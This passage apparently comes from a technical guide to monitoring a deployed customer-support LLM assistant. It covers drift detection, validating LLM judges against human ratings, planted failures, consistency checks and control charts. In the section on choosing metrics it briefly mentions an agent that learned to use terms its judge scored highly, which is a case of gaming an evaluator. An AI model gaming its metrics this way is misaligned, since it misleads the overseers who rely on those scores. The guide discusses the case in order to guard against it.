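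Even if nothing has changed, the real value exceeds this threshold about 5% of the time, so false alarms accumulate when a company runs the test every day. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) studied this problem by running five detectors over simulated 30-day periods.

The shuffle accounts for sampling noise but not for ordinary variation. Customers may ask about different things on Mondays and Saturdays, and with large enough windows the test will detect that difference every week. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports a similar problem with using KS tests to monitor a safety classifier's scores. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless traffic came from five varied sources, including creative writing and computer code. Recalibrating the threshold on representative traffic reduced it to 2.6%. The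 support company could similarly calculate the drift between many pairs of ordinary past weeks and set its threshold above nearly all of those values.

### Why small harmful changes disappear in the average

Suppose 5% of the support company's traffic moves to a new topic, such as a product recall, and the other 95% keeps its old mix. The new average embedding is then:

new average = 0.95 × old average + 0.05 × average for the recall topic

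The average embedding has moved by only 5% of the distance between the old traffic and the recall topic. MMD is also a distance between two averages, calculated after the similarity score has mapped the embeddings into a larger space, so it too is 5% of its value for a complete change. MMD² is then 0.05², or 0.25%, of its value for a complete change. If a complete change would give an MMD² of 0.20, this one gives 0.0005.

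Random noise in MMD² is roughly inversely proportional to the number of conversations, so detecting the 5% change takes about 400 times as many conversations as detecting a complete one. Because MMD compares every pair of conversations, it also takes about 160,000 times as many comparisons.

Harmful changes can be even smaller. The assistant's failure rate could double from 1% to 2% because it mishandles a new kind of request that makes up only 1% of traffic. MMD² would then be 0.01% of what it would be if all traffic were that kind of request. If a Christmas rush turned 30% of traffic into gift questions that were just as far from the usual traffic, MMD² would be 900 times as large, even if the assistant answered them all well.

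Measuring drift separately for each segment reduces the problem. Suppose the new requests all concern refunds, which make up 5% of traffic. The new requests are then 20% of conversations in that segment, so MMD² is 4% of its full value, 400 times higher than for the traffic as a whole. The segment has a twentieth as many conversations, so noise is about 20 times higher and the signal-to-noise ratio rises about 20-fold. The gain will be smaller if the new refund requests resemble the old ones, and each extra segment adds another test that can raise a false alarm.

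### How well the detectors work

Experiments confirm the effect of dilution. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared drift detectors on images they had altered in various ways. With 100 new images, their best method detected the change 64% of the time when every image was altered, but only 25% of the time when a tenth were. Even with 10,000 images, it detected the change only 66% of the time when a tenth were altered. Running a separate KS test on each number worked about as well as MMD, despite the stricter thresholds.

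Results on images don't necessarily carry over to text. *DetAIL* (2022), which describes a drift tool for language, cites a 2021 study that compared several standard tests on document embeddings and called for detectors designed for text. Researchers are still developing such detectors. *ASK-NN* (2026) proposes a test based on each text's nearest neighbours, and uses human-written and LLM-written texts as a hard benchmark because the two are so similar.

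The choice of embedding model seems to matter less. In *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data*, Khaki, Aditya and colleagues (2023) changed the balance of two categories in news articles and customer reviews, then measured MMD with four embedding models. All four performed similarly, though larger models and those designed to embed whole sentences tended to detect the change sooner.

Complete changes in text are easy to detect. Leong fed harmless prompts to four safety classifiers, then switched to mostly harmful ones. MMD on the classifiers' embeddings detected all 120 changes at the first opportunity, using windows of just 100 prompts. Detection speed therefore couldn't distinguish larger changes from smaller ones. False-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 10% across the classifiers, each measured on only 30 unchanged windows.

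Partial changes were harder to detect. In a simulation using the classifiers' scores instead of their embeddings, a KS monitor with a 100-score window detected a change 80% of the time only when it affected at least 20% of the traffic. For the support company, that would be 20,000 conversations a day, 20 times the number that currently fail. Leong notes that the experiments tested whether monitors detect a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

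### Drift without worse answers, and worse answers without drift

Input drift and quality can change independently, as these examples from the support company show:

| Event | Drift in customers' messages | Drift in replies | Quality of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers ask for gift ideas, which the assistant handles well | Rises | Rises | Holds |
| The refund period changes, but the assistant keeps quoting the old one | None | None | Falls |
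| A new model version makes more mistakes | None | Probably rises | Falls |
| The company replaces its embedding model | Appears to rise | Appears to rise | Holds |

Rabanser and colleagues found clear cases of harmless drift. In one test, a classifier trained on photographs of objects taken from one side received photographs taken from the other side. The drift detectors raised an alarm, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The detectors also found drift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes leaned at slightly different angles. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains that harmless drift can trigger alarms because tests on inputs take no account of the model's performance.

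The outdated refund policy is the more dangerous case, because nothing drifts while the answers are wrong. Correcting the policy page will change the replies, so a drift alarm on replies could go off when the problem ends instead of when it begins. Label-free monitors can miss failures in conventional models too. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) found that a simulated classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 and that none of the label-free monitors reliably signaled the drop.

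Drift in replies is better suited to detecting a new model version. *The Dice Roll Method* cites research showing that ChatGPT's accuracy and style changed between snapshots while the version name stayed the same. *You've Changed* (2025) tries to detect such replacements by applying KS tests to linguistic features of several thousand short texts from the model. If the company sends the same questions each time, a change in customers' requests can't explain a difference in the replies. But the difference shows only that the model writes differently, which would also happen if the new model were better.

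Replacing the embedding model causes a false alarm because two models give the same text unrelated lists of numbers. The company has to embed the reference window again with the new model before measuring drift. It can detect an unannounced replacement by embedding a few fixed texts every day, since their embeddings should not change unless the model does.

Replacing the embedding model can also make other metrics unreliable. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from their embeddings, then added random noise to the embeddings to imitate a model update. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than chance, while its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. A company that monitored the classifier's confidence could easily have missed how badly it was performing.

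The paper describes the noise as a rotation of about one degree, but noise of the stated size in each of 896 dimensions would rotate an embedding by about 30 degrees. The experiment therefore shows what can happen after a large change, and it did not include an update to a real model.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, try to ignore harmless drift by measuring disagreement among predictions. They train a classifier that can produce many slightly different versions of its predictions, and record how much these versions differ from its main prediction on familiar data. The method raises an alarm only if the largest disagreement on new data exceeds nearly all of the recorded values. They tested it on medical records and images, where a model chooses from fixed categories. Applying it to a support assistant would require a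 way to decide whether two written replies disagree, and it still wouldn't catch the old refund policy if every version repeated it.

### Does more drift mean worse answers?

Khaki and colleagues found a fairly strong relation between drift and performance at Amazon. They monitored a classifier that recognises sentences about shopping, using about three years of labelled data in monthly batches. The correlation between MMD and the classifier's AUROC was −0.65, so drift accounted for about 43% of the variation in AUROC. However, drift rose and performance fell over the period, and any two quantities with steady trends will correlate, so the result doesn't show that a sudden rise in drift would have predicted a bad month.

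Seegmiller and Preum (2026) ran the most direct test on LLMs in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They trained three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on requests from one period, user group or region in WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI's models. They then gave each model requests from another period, group or region. GPT-4o compared each model's replies with those of an "oracle", the same base model trained on data that included the new kind of request.

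They measured drift with MAUVE, which sorts embeddings into clusters and scores the similarity of two collections from 0 to 1. Random samples from the same data scored 0.96. These are the averages for the three models:

| Difference between training and test requests | MAUVE similarity | Oracle won | Original model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
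| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The longer the gap between the training requests and the test requests, the more the requests differed and the more often the original model tended to lose. But this relation did not hold across the three kinds of change. Requests from a new user group had drifted least, yet the original models lost about twice as often on them as on requests from a later period. A company that had used its past requests to decide how much drift to tolerate would have badly underestimated the effect of new users.

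The choice of drift measure mattered too. Perplexity, calculated with the trained model, gave values much closer to those for random samples than MAUVE did.

These losses show how much a model could gain from training on the new requests, not how often it fails, because a reply that lost to the oracle's may still have been acceptable. The researchers noticed that heavy users tended to send the same template repeatedly, so the oracle may have trained on near copies of some test requests, which would exaggerate its advantage. A support company that gives a large general-purpose model its policy documents probably depends less on a close match between training requests and live traffic.

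### Measuring drift without reading private text

Microsoft's system, ProxyDrift, replaces embeddings with the 21 readable descriptors mentioned earlier. Simple code computes four of them, including query length, and a language model assigns the other 17. Every day, Microsoft counts how often each value occurs and how often pairs of values occur together.

For each descriptor, Levit and colleagues measure the Jensen-Shannon distance between two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no values in common. They convert it into an alignment score:

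alignment = 1 − distance / average distance after shuffling

The shuffling reassigns the percentages at random, so informal requests might get the percentage that belonged to formal ones. If the real distance is 0.1 and the average after 50,000 shuffles is 0.4, the alignment is 0.75. Negative results count as zero. Unlike a permutation test on conversations, this does not show whether the remaining difference is larger than sampling noise. An overall score combines the descriptors using weights set by experts, and descriptors that largely repeat one another count for less.

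Levit and colleagues used the score to compare test sets with a week of real requests for Excel files. The old hand-made test set scored 0.28, and a synthetic set built to match the traffic scored 0.92. The 0.92 measures how well the synthetic set matched production, not how stable production was over time. On a five-point scale, an LLM judge gave the Excel assistant an average of 4.29 for accuracy on the old set but 3.71 on the synthetic one, so the old set had probably made the assistant look better than it was.

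Most descriptors are only weakly linked to user satisfaction. In 5,293 sessions with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, seven of the 21 descriptors, including intent, emotion and subject area, consistently helped predict the rating. None removed more than about 3% of the uncertainty about it.

Particular values were more informative. Users whose requests showed frustration gave a thumbs-down 93% of the time. It is hard to tell how unusual that is, because the paper gives the overall thumbs-up share as 70.5% in one place and 27% in another. Frustration may also result from an earlier bad answer, which would make it closer to a complaint than an early warning.

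In a second study, segments helped engineers improve answers even though the statistical evidence was weak. Among questions about existing Excel files, those that involved formulas, filters, charts or cell styling received more thumbs-down than average, but none of the four differences was statistically significant. Engineers inspected how the product passed spreadsheets to the model and found that it dropped some of this information to save space. After they restored details such as formulas and filter settings, the answers in 8 of 20 sampled failures became satisfactory. Levit and colleagues have not yet tested whether changes in the descriptors track quality metrics in live use.

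### Using drift to decide what to read

Drift measures are most useful for discovering uses that nobody planned for. If customers start asking the support assistant whether a product is safe during pregnancy, a judge that checks only refund terms will not catch a bad answer. The embeddings of these questions will form a new cluster, which can be found without scoring criteria or anticipating the topic.

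A drift score for all traffic would probably miss such a cluster while it is small. Rabanser and colleagues suggest searching for individual outliers when only about 10% of the data has changed. *Text-ADBench* (2025) found that simple ways of finding outliers, such as measuring the distance to a text's nearest neighbours, worked as well as deep-learning detectors on LLM embeddings.

Somebody then has to read the unusual conversations to find out whether the assistant handles them badly. Rabanser and colleagues took the classifier trained to tell the two windows apart, used it to select the new examples that least resembled the old ones, and checked the main model's accuracy on those. In their image experiments, this distinguished harmful from harmless drift with labels for 0.1% to 1% of the examples.

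The selected conversations are not a random sample, so their failure rate does not apply to all traffic. Suppose staff read 100 conversations about product safety and find 20 failures. If those 100 are typical of the topic, and the topic makes up 3% of traffic, it contributes about 0.6 percentage points to the assistant's overall failure rate.

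## Experiments on choosing between candidate metrics

Judges, uncertainty scores, source checks and drift measures work well on some data and badly on other data, so a company has to test candidate metrics on its own assistant. If it has human ratings for some conversations, it can compare each metric with them. Without ratings, it can still test whether a metric detects damage that staff introduce deliberately, and whether the metric's verdicts contradict one another.

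### Agreement with human ratings

Suppose the support company is choosing between three judges. One passes every conversation. The existing judge has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity. A more cautious judge has only 30% sensitivity but 99.9% specificity. With a true failure rate of 1%, they compare as follows:

| Judge | Agreement with reviewers | Cohen's kappa | Youden's J | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
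| Passes everything | 99.0% | 0 | 0 | No flags |
| Existing judge | 96.9% | 0.36 | 0.87 | 23% |
| Cautious judge | 99.2% | 0.43 | 0.30 | 75% |

Raw agreement ranks the judge that never finds a failure above the one that finds 90% of them, because almost every conversation is acceptable and should pass.

Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected measure, has this formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

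The existing judge passes 96.13% of conversations and reviewers pass 99%. If their verdicts were independent, they would agree 95.21% of the time (0.9613 × 0.99 + 0.0387 × 0.01). They actually agree 96.93% of the time, so kappa is (0.9693 − 0.9521) / (1 − 0.9521), or 0.36. For the judge that passes everything, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 99%, so kappa is zero.

Kappa depends on how common failures are. The existing judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would have a kappa of 0.86 on a test sample in which 20% of conversations fail. J, the share of failures flagged minus the share of acceptable outputs flagged, would still be 0.87.

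*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by J or by the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks them identically. It shows that, when comparing two systems, accuracy, precision and F1 (a combination of precision and sensitivity) can favour judges that distort the systems' failure rates.

J ignores the noise that false flags add, though, which matters when failures are rare. No single metric is enough to choose the best judge for every purpose. For getting more precise estimates from the same human labels, the useful quantity is *ρ*², which is 0.20 for the existing judge and 0.22 for the cautious one, so they are about equally good. For staff who read flagged conversations, the cautious judge wastes far less time but misses 700 of the 1,000 daily failures.

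### When more than one rating is defensible

These measures assume that each conversation has one right verdict. Suppose the assistant states the refund deadline correctly but doesn't mention that the shoes must be unworn. A reviewer might find both "pass" and "fail" reasonable and, if forced to choose, pick "pass". A judge with the same view might pick "fail", and the two would count as disagreeing even though both find either verdict reasonable.

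In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) tested nine commercial LLMs as judges on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. The judges picked a single rating for items and also marked every rating they judged reasonable. They resolved borderline cases very differently. On a task about the fluency of summaries, a judge that picked the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one an estimated 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the judge.

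The researchers then chose the best judge according to various measures of agreement with people, and checked how well it decided which outputs to block or estimated how common a property is. Judges chosen by agreement with single ratings performed as much as 31% worse than those chosen with multiple ratings. On the fluency task, the judge chosen using one agreement measure gave an estimate of the share of fluent summaries that was 28 percentage points further off than the best judge's. The 31% figure rests partly on simulation, because the human raters had given only single ratings and the researchers had to make assumptions about which other ratings they would have accepted.

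Guerdan and colleagues recommend writing instructions that settle borderline cases, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe". The UNCLEAR verdict in the earlier refund prompt does this for the judge, but human reviewers need the same option. If instructions can't settle every case, raters can mark all the ratings they would accept. A company that already has single ratings can ask people to rate a small subset both ways, choosing one rating and also marking all the acceptable ones. In the experiments, 100 such items worked almost as well as marking all acceptable ratings for the whole set.

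### Can a judge replace a reviewer?

Reviewers also disagree with each other, so no fixed level of kappa is good enough for every task. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead compare the judge with individual reviewers. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the test then runs as follows:

1. Leave out one reviewer. On each item, compare how well that reviewer and the judge match the remaining reviewers.
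2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the reviewer, and the share on which the reviewer does at least as well as the judge.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the reviewer's share minus a margin, which allows for the judge being cheaper.
4. Repeat this for every reviewer, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

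On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six LLMs they tried passed with some prompt.

A useless judge can pass the basic version of the test when failures are rare. Suppose three reviewers label 100 conversations, agree on all of them and find one failure. A judge that labels every conversation acceptable does at least as well as each reviewer on 99 conversations, and each reviewer does at least as well as the judge on all 100. The two rates differ by 0.01, which is well within a margin of 0.1, so the judge passes. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified version for unbalanced labels.

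The test also requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement, which 11 of its 20 datasets did not meet. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item and replaces one at random with the judge's. It then measures agreement before and after the replacement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but works for more than two raters. The judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10% in at least 95% of the draws. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, the replacement may lower it to about 0.56. In the example with one failure in 100 conversations, a judge that labels every conversation a pass would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.5 and so fail the test.

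Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs as judges. With a standard prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed, and 95 passed with the best prompt for each. Whether a judge passed depended most on the dataset. Every judge passed on one dataset and none passed on four others, including one where people agreed very closely (an alpha of 0.90) but the best judge lowered alpha to 0.61. On one image dataset with known correct answers, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

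About 100 items often gave the same verdict as 300. A random sample of 100 of the support company's conversations would contain about one failure, so the company would have to add conversations that staff already suspect are bad.

Failing the test is a good reason not to replace reviewers with that judge, but passing shows only that the judge is about as good as a typical reviewer at capturing what reviewers agree on. If all the reviewers mistakenly apply last year's refund policy, a judge that does the same will pass. Passing also means little when reviewers barely agree, because in simulations a random judge began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend running the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

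### Planted failures

Staff can create test cases with known verdicts by putting faults into good replies. MagicSchool tests its graders on synthetic failures of this kind. The support company could take 50 replies about refunds, check that they are right, and then change the deadline in each to a wrong one. If the judge flags 45 of the 50, its sensitivity to wrong deadlines is about 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 96%.

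The judge also has to grade the original replies, since a judge that fails every reply would catch all 50. *AutoMetrics* (2025), which describes a tool for generating metrics, therefore tests whether a metric gives lower scores to outputs that an LLM has deliberately made worse (sensitivity) and whether its scores stay the same when a change should not affect quality (stability).

The planted failures should vary in severity. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares six metrics for explanations of model predictions, but its design also works for chat replies. It takes an explanation, creates progressively worse versions, and records how often each metric ranks the original above each of them. The support company could remove one condition from a refund reply, then two, then all of them. A metric whose score changes only when every condition is missing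 is too coarse for monitoring refunds.

Some metrics fail even simple tests, such as whether they give damaged text a lower score. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) reports that on one dataset, a kind of damage called "deletion and completion" lowered scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.39 standard deviations and scores from GPT-4o-mini by 0.13. It barely changed scores from BERTScore, which compares a text's embeddings with those of a reference. On another dataset, the same kind of damage raised one metric's scores by 0.56 standard deviations.

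A metric that misses most planted failures of one kind is unsuitable for detecting that kind. Catching them is weaker evidence that the metric works, because real failures are often subtler and staff can plant only failures they have thought of. Planted failures also don't measure specificity on live traffic, but the flag rate puts a lower bound on it if failures are rare. The existing judge flags 3.87% of conversations, so its specificity would be about 96% even if every flag were false.

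### Making the assistant worse on purpose

The company can also damage the whole assistant instead of editing single replies. It replays stored requests through a copy with a weaker model or with some policy documents removed, so no customer sees the results. It then compares the change in each metric with that metric's normal variation from day to day. A harmless change, such as an instruction to phrase replies differently, serves as a control. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

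| Metric | Normal daily variation | Change after removing documents | Change after harmless rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's failure rate | 0.2 points | 1.7 points (8.5 times normal) | 0.2 points (1 time) |
| Average perplexity | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.5 times) | 0.04 (2 times) |
| Embedding drift in replies | 0.001 | 0.008 (8 times) | 0.010 (10 times) |

Perplexity would not reveal the loss of documents here, because the change is smaller than its normal daily variation. Embedding drift responds strongly to the loss, but just as strongly to the harmless rewording.

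Someone still has to confirm that the damaged version gives worse answers. If the missing documents cover products that nobody asks about, a good metric's score should not change. With the student chatbot described earlier, the GPT-5.4 judge's scores hardly changed between the uncompressed and compressed copies. Without the human scores, nobody could have told whether the judge had missed a drop in quality or the compression was harmless.

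This method can't test user signals because no user sees the replies. Each kind of damage also represents only one cause of failure, so a judge that detects missing documents may still fail to detect an outdated one.

### Consistency tests

If a judge ranks answer A above B, B above C, and C above A, at least one of the three verdicts must be wrong. Checking for such contradictions can therefore reveal errors without ground-truth labels.

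*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 LLM judges on 650 questions with six answers each. The answers came from six models of very different ability in an easy set and from a single model in a hard set. Each judge compared all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question. The researchers counted how often swapping the order changed the preference, and how many verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking.

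| Judge | Pairs changed by swapping, easy set | Pairs changed by swapping, hard set | Changes needed per 30 verdicts, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 50% | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% | 8.9 |

If the answers have a true ranking, the last column gives the minimum number of errors. In that case Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, got at least 14% of its verdicts on the hard set wrong. Nearly all of these errors come from order swaps. Swapping the order changed its verdict on a quarter of the 15 pairs, which accounts for 3.75 of the 4.1 errors, and contradictions between different pairs add only about 0.3. A company that wants a quick check could therefore just swap the order of the answers.

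The less consistent judges also made more errors on two benchmarks with known answers, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89. A full run costs less than $7, so measuring consistency is a cheap way to eliminate weak candidates.

A judge can be consistent but wrong, for example if it always prefers the longer answer. Consistency in comparing answers also may not carry over to scoring them one at a time. When Feng and colleagues had the judges score each answer separately, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores matched its own comparisons on 69% of pairs in the easy set and about a third in the hard set. GPT-5-Chat was less consistent in comparisons, but its scores matched them more often, on 78% of easy pairs and 42% of hard ones.

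The support company could write consistency tests for single replies instead. If its judge fails a reply for a wrong deadline, the judge should also fail the same reply with a wrong refund amount added.

### A screening study without expert ratings

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* combines several of these checks. The researchers trained two small models to coach dental-hygiene students, using three amounts of training data for each. Five judges then scored the models' 1,200 replies on seven criteria. Three judges were open models that can run locally, and the other two were the hosted models Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

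*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* sets out six stages:

1. Decide what to measure.
2. Audit the raw scores.
3. Compare the local judges with the hosted ones.
4. Check for bias towards related models.
5. Check whether the choice of coaching model depends on the judge.
6. Compare the judges with experts.

The researchers completed the first five but have not yet done the expert comparison.

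The audit found problems that an average would have hidden. One local judge omitted at least one score on 10% of replies, and rerunning it left the same gaps. In four of the six groups, GPT-6.1 Sol gave every reply full marks for following instructions. Scores that hardly vary also make agreement between judges look better than it is. The two hosted judges gave identical relevance scores to 92% of replies, but the rank correlation was only 0.56.

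The length limit had cut off 35 replies, and nearly all of them had drifted into repeated, unrelated or invented text, so they could serve the same purpose as deliberately planted failures. All five judges scored them lower than the other replies on instruction following, by 0.17 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. But one local judge, Granite 4.2 30B, rated them almost as relevant as the other replies (0.98 compared with 0.99), and GPT-6.1 Sol rated them slightly more complete than the others (0.81 compared with 0.78). The researchers count this as a failure, though a reply can cover every important point before it turns into nonsense.

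To remain a candidate, a local judge had to correlate with the hosted judges about as well as they did with each other on at least four of the seven criteria. Of the three local judges, only Granite failed. The requirement is weak because the hosted judges' correlation with each other was 0.34 on safety and at most 0.58 on any criterion, and because the comparison, with at most 400 replies per criterion, could easily miss a real difference.

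When judges differ, measuring their agreement also can't establish which one is right. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 121 of 400 replies for invented claims, including 39 that no other judge flagged. It may have caught mistakes that the others missed, or it may have been too strict. Only the expert stage, which is missing, could have established which explanation is correct.

### Recalibrating a judge

A judge's agreement with reviewers can also fall after the company has chosen that judge, even if neither the model nor the prompt changes. Customers may bring new kinds of cases, or the company may change its policy on what counts as acceptable.

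Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested whether automatic changes to the judge's prompt can fix this. They used German and English shopping conversations that people had scored from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Two judges, GPT-5.4-nano and a version of Gemma 4, each scored sequences of 500 turns. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of human scores. Software updated the prompt at up to six scheduled points, using only feedback from turns the judge had already scored. Some methods rewrote the scoring criteria, others added examples, and some did both.

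In sequences that began with low scores, one method that rewrote the scoring criteria cut GPT-5.4-nano's median error by 58% before the change, compared with the original prompt. Its error was 12% higher than the original prompt's immediately after the change, but 25% lower by the end. Across the experiment, all 12 combinations of judge and method lost some of their advantage after the change and ended ahead of the original prompt, but most did not return to their earlier level. Kleinkop and colleagues suggest that tuning on past feedback can make a prompt too specialised, although their experiment doesn't establish the cause.

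Updating the prompt when errors rise can work better than updating it on a fixed schedule. For the same method, the overall error was 0.53 points with scheduled updates and 0.47 when the software updated the prompt whenever the average error over the latest 20 turns reached 0.4. The error-based trigger required more frequent updates. A slower trigger, with a window of 50 turns and a threshold of 0.6, did worse than the schedule, with an error of 0.56.

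In the experiment, the software immediately received a human score for every turn, which the support company would not have. Twenty random labelled conversations would usually contain no failures, so the judge's error rate on them would be weak evidence of whether it still catches failures. When the refund policy changes, the company would do better to update the policy text that the judge reads and immediately test the judge on new planted failures.

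Each new prompt may have a different sensitivity and specificity, so the company needs new labels before it corrects the failure rate. Running the old and new prompts on the same week of conversations shows how much of any jump on the dashboard comes from the change in prompt.

### Criteria for the choice

A metric is worth running only if its result could change what someone does. The company might use a judge to decide whether to withdraw a new model or to pick conversations for staff to read, and the earlier comparison shows that the best judge can differ between these uses. If nobody can name a decision that would depend on average perplexity, there is little reason to put it on the dashboard.

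A metric is valid if it tracks the failure the company cares about. Human labels on the company's own traffic are the best evidence of validity, while planted failures and consistency tests mainly reduce the number of candidates that need labels. A metric must also be sensitive to real change. A judge may agree well with reviewers on individual replies, but the failure rate it reports may vary so much from day to day that a doubling of failures goes unnoticed.

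These tests apply to one metric at a time, but a company usually runs several. *Litmus* (2026), a system that designs sets of 12 to 14 metrics without labels, also measures the set's coverage and its redundancy. Redundancy is the share of metric pairs that measure largely the same behaviour. For example, three judges that all grade courtesy would cost three times as much as one and still miss a wrong deadline.

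The choice between metrics also depends on how much staff time each one uses. The existing judge raises 2,970 false flags a day, and the cautious judge raises 99. At three minutes per flag, reading a day's false flags would take almost 150 hours with the existing judge and about five hours with the cautious one.

Finally, a metric should be hard to game. Once engineers tune the assistant to raise a score, the score can improve without the answers getting better, as happened with the agent that learned to use terms that its judge scored highly. *Scoring Rules!* tests metrics against manipulation as well as damage. The support company could do the same by adding confident explanations and irrelevant policy quotations to replies that reviewers have failed, then counting how many the judge now passes.

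## Setting alarms for a change over time

Once the support company has chosen a metric, it has to decide how far the metric must move before someone investigates. The failure rate on the dashboard varies by chance every day, so staff will investigate random changes if the limit is too tight. But a bad release could run for weeks if the limit is too loose.

### Control charts

Suppose the company saves money by having the judge grade a random 500 conversations a day instead of all 100,000, and the apparent failure rate is usually 4%. A control chart compares each day's rate with a limit, conventionally three standard errors above the usual rate. The standard error is:

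√(0.04 × 0.96 / 500) = 0.0088, or about 0.9 percentage points

That puts the limit at about 6.6%. If the apparent rate rises to 6% and stays there, the chart raises an alarm on only about 28% of days. With this judge's error rates, such a rise means the true failure rate has tripled, from about 1.1% to 3.4%.

If nothing changes, the chart raises a false alarm about once in 740 days. That estimate uses the normal approximation, which understates the probability of high counts when failures are rare. An exact calculation gives about once in 460 days.

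The company can detect changes sooner by accepting more false alarms or by grading more conversations:

| Conversations graded per day | Limit | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a rise to 5% | Days to detect a rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 standard errors | 740 | 21 | 3.6 |
| 500 | 2 standard errors | 44 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| 2,000 | 3 standard errors | 740 | 3.9 | 1.1 |

*Averages, using the normal approximation.*

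*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) says that an alarm rule for monitoring should limit false alarms while keeping the delay between a change and its alarm short. The same method works for other scores, such as the refusal rate or how often people correct the assistant.

Xie also warns that successive interactions with an LLM are not independent, because users react to earlier answers and the system's context changes. The standard error formula assumes independence. If the 500 conversations came from 100 customers, and verdicts on the same customer's conversations had a correlation of 0.2, the real standard error would be 34% larger. The chart would then raise a false alarm about once in 80 days instead of once in 740. Sampling one conversation per customer avoids the correlation between conversations from the same customer.

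A different drawback of grading everything is that the company can't base the limit on the standard error, which is only 0.06 points with 100,000 verdicts a day. It has to use normal daily variation instead, as with drift scores. If the standard deviation between normal days is 0.2 points, a limit 0.6 points above the usual rate would still catch a doubling of the true failure rate, from 1% to 2%, on about 91% of days.

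### Adding up small shifts

A basic control chart uses each day's result alone, so it is slow to detect a small, lasting rise. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the daily excesses:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + today's rate − usual rate − *k*)

The chart raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, *h*. Subtracting *k* makes the total tend to fall back to zero on normal days. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026), recommends setting *k* to half the shift the chart should detect. For a shift of that size, this choice of *k* gives the shortest average delay of any chart with the same average time between false alarms.

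To detect a rise from 4% to 5%, the support company would set *k* to 0.5 points. An *h* of 3.7 points then gives a false alarm about once in 740 days, as before. Suppose the next six daily rates are 5.2%, 4.8%, 5.6%, 5.0%, 5.4% and 5.8%. The running totals are 0.7, 1.0, 2.1, 2.6, 3.5 and 4.8. The total first exceeds *h* on the sixth day, so the chart raises an alarm then, even though every daily rate was well below the basic chart's 6.6% limit.

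On average, this CUSUM chart detects a rise to 5% in about 8 days, compared with 21 for the basic chart. The difference is small for a rise to 6%, which takes about 3 days to detect with the CUSUM chart and 3.6 with the basic chart. A company can run both charts, but it then has to allow for false alarms from each.

### Why repeated tests at the 5% level fail

Some teams run an ordinary significance test for a change in the failure rate every time new data arrive, and raise an alarm if the result is significant at the 5% level. As with daily drift tests, false alarms accumulate, and 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

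Errors still build up when tests use accumulating data, though more slowly because the tests overlap. If the company tests all the data so far after each day, the chance of a false alarm is about 19% after ten days and 37% after 100. With enough tests, a false alarm is certain. The statistician Francis Anscombe called this practice "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954 (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022, *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*).

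*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applied a rolling z-test to an LLM judge's scores, comparing the average of recent scores with a baseline after every new score, at the 5% level. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed, and on 67% in a second dataset. Li describes this test as the industry default. In streams where the judge did change, 16 of the test's 60 alarms on the first dataset came before the change, which made the test seem faster than it was.

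A control chart also tests the data repeatedly. It works because its limit is much stricter and its designer sets it based on the average time between false alarms, not the error rate of a single test.

### Betting against "nothing has changed"

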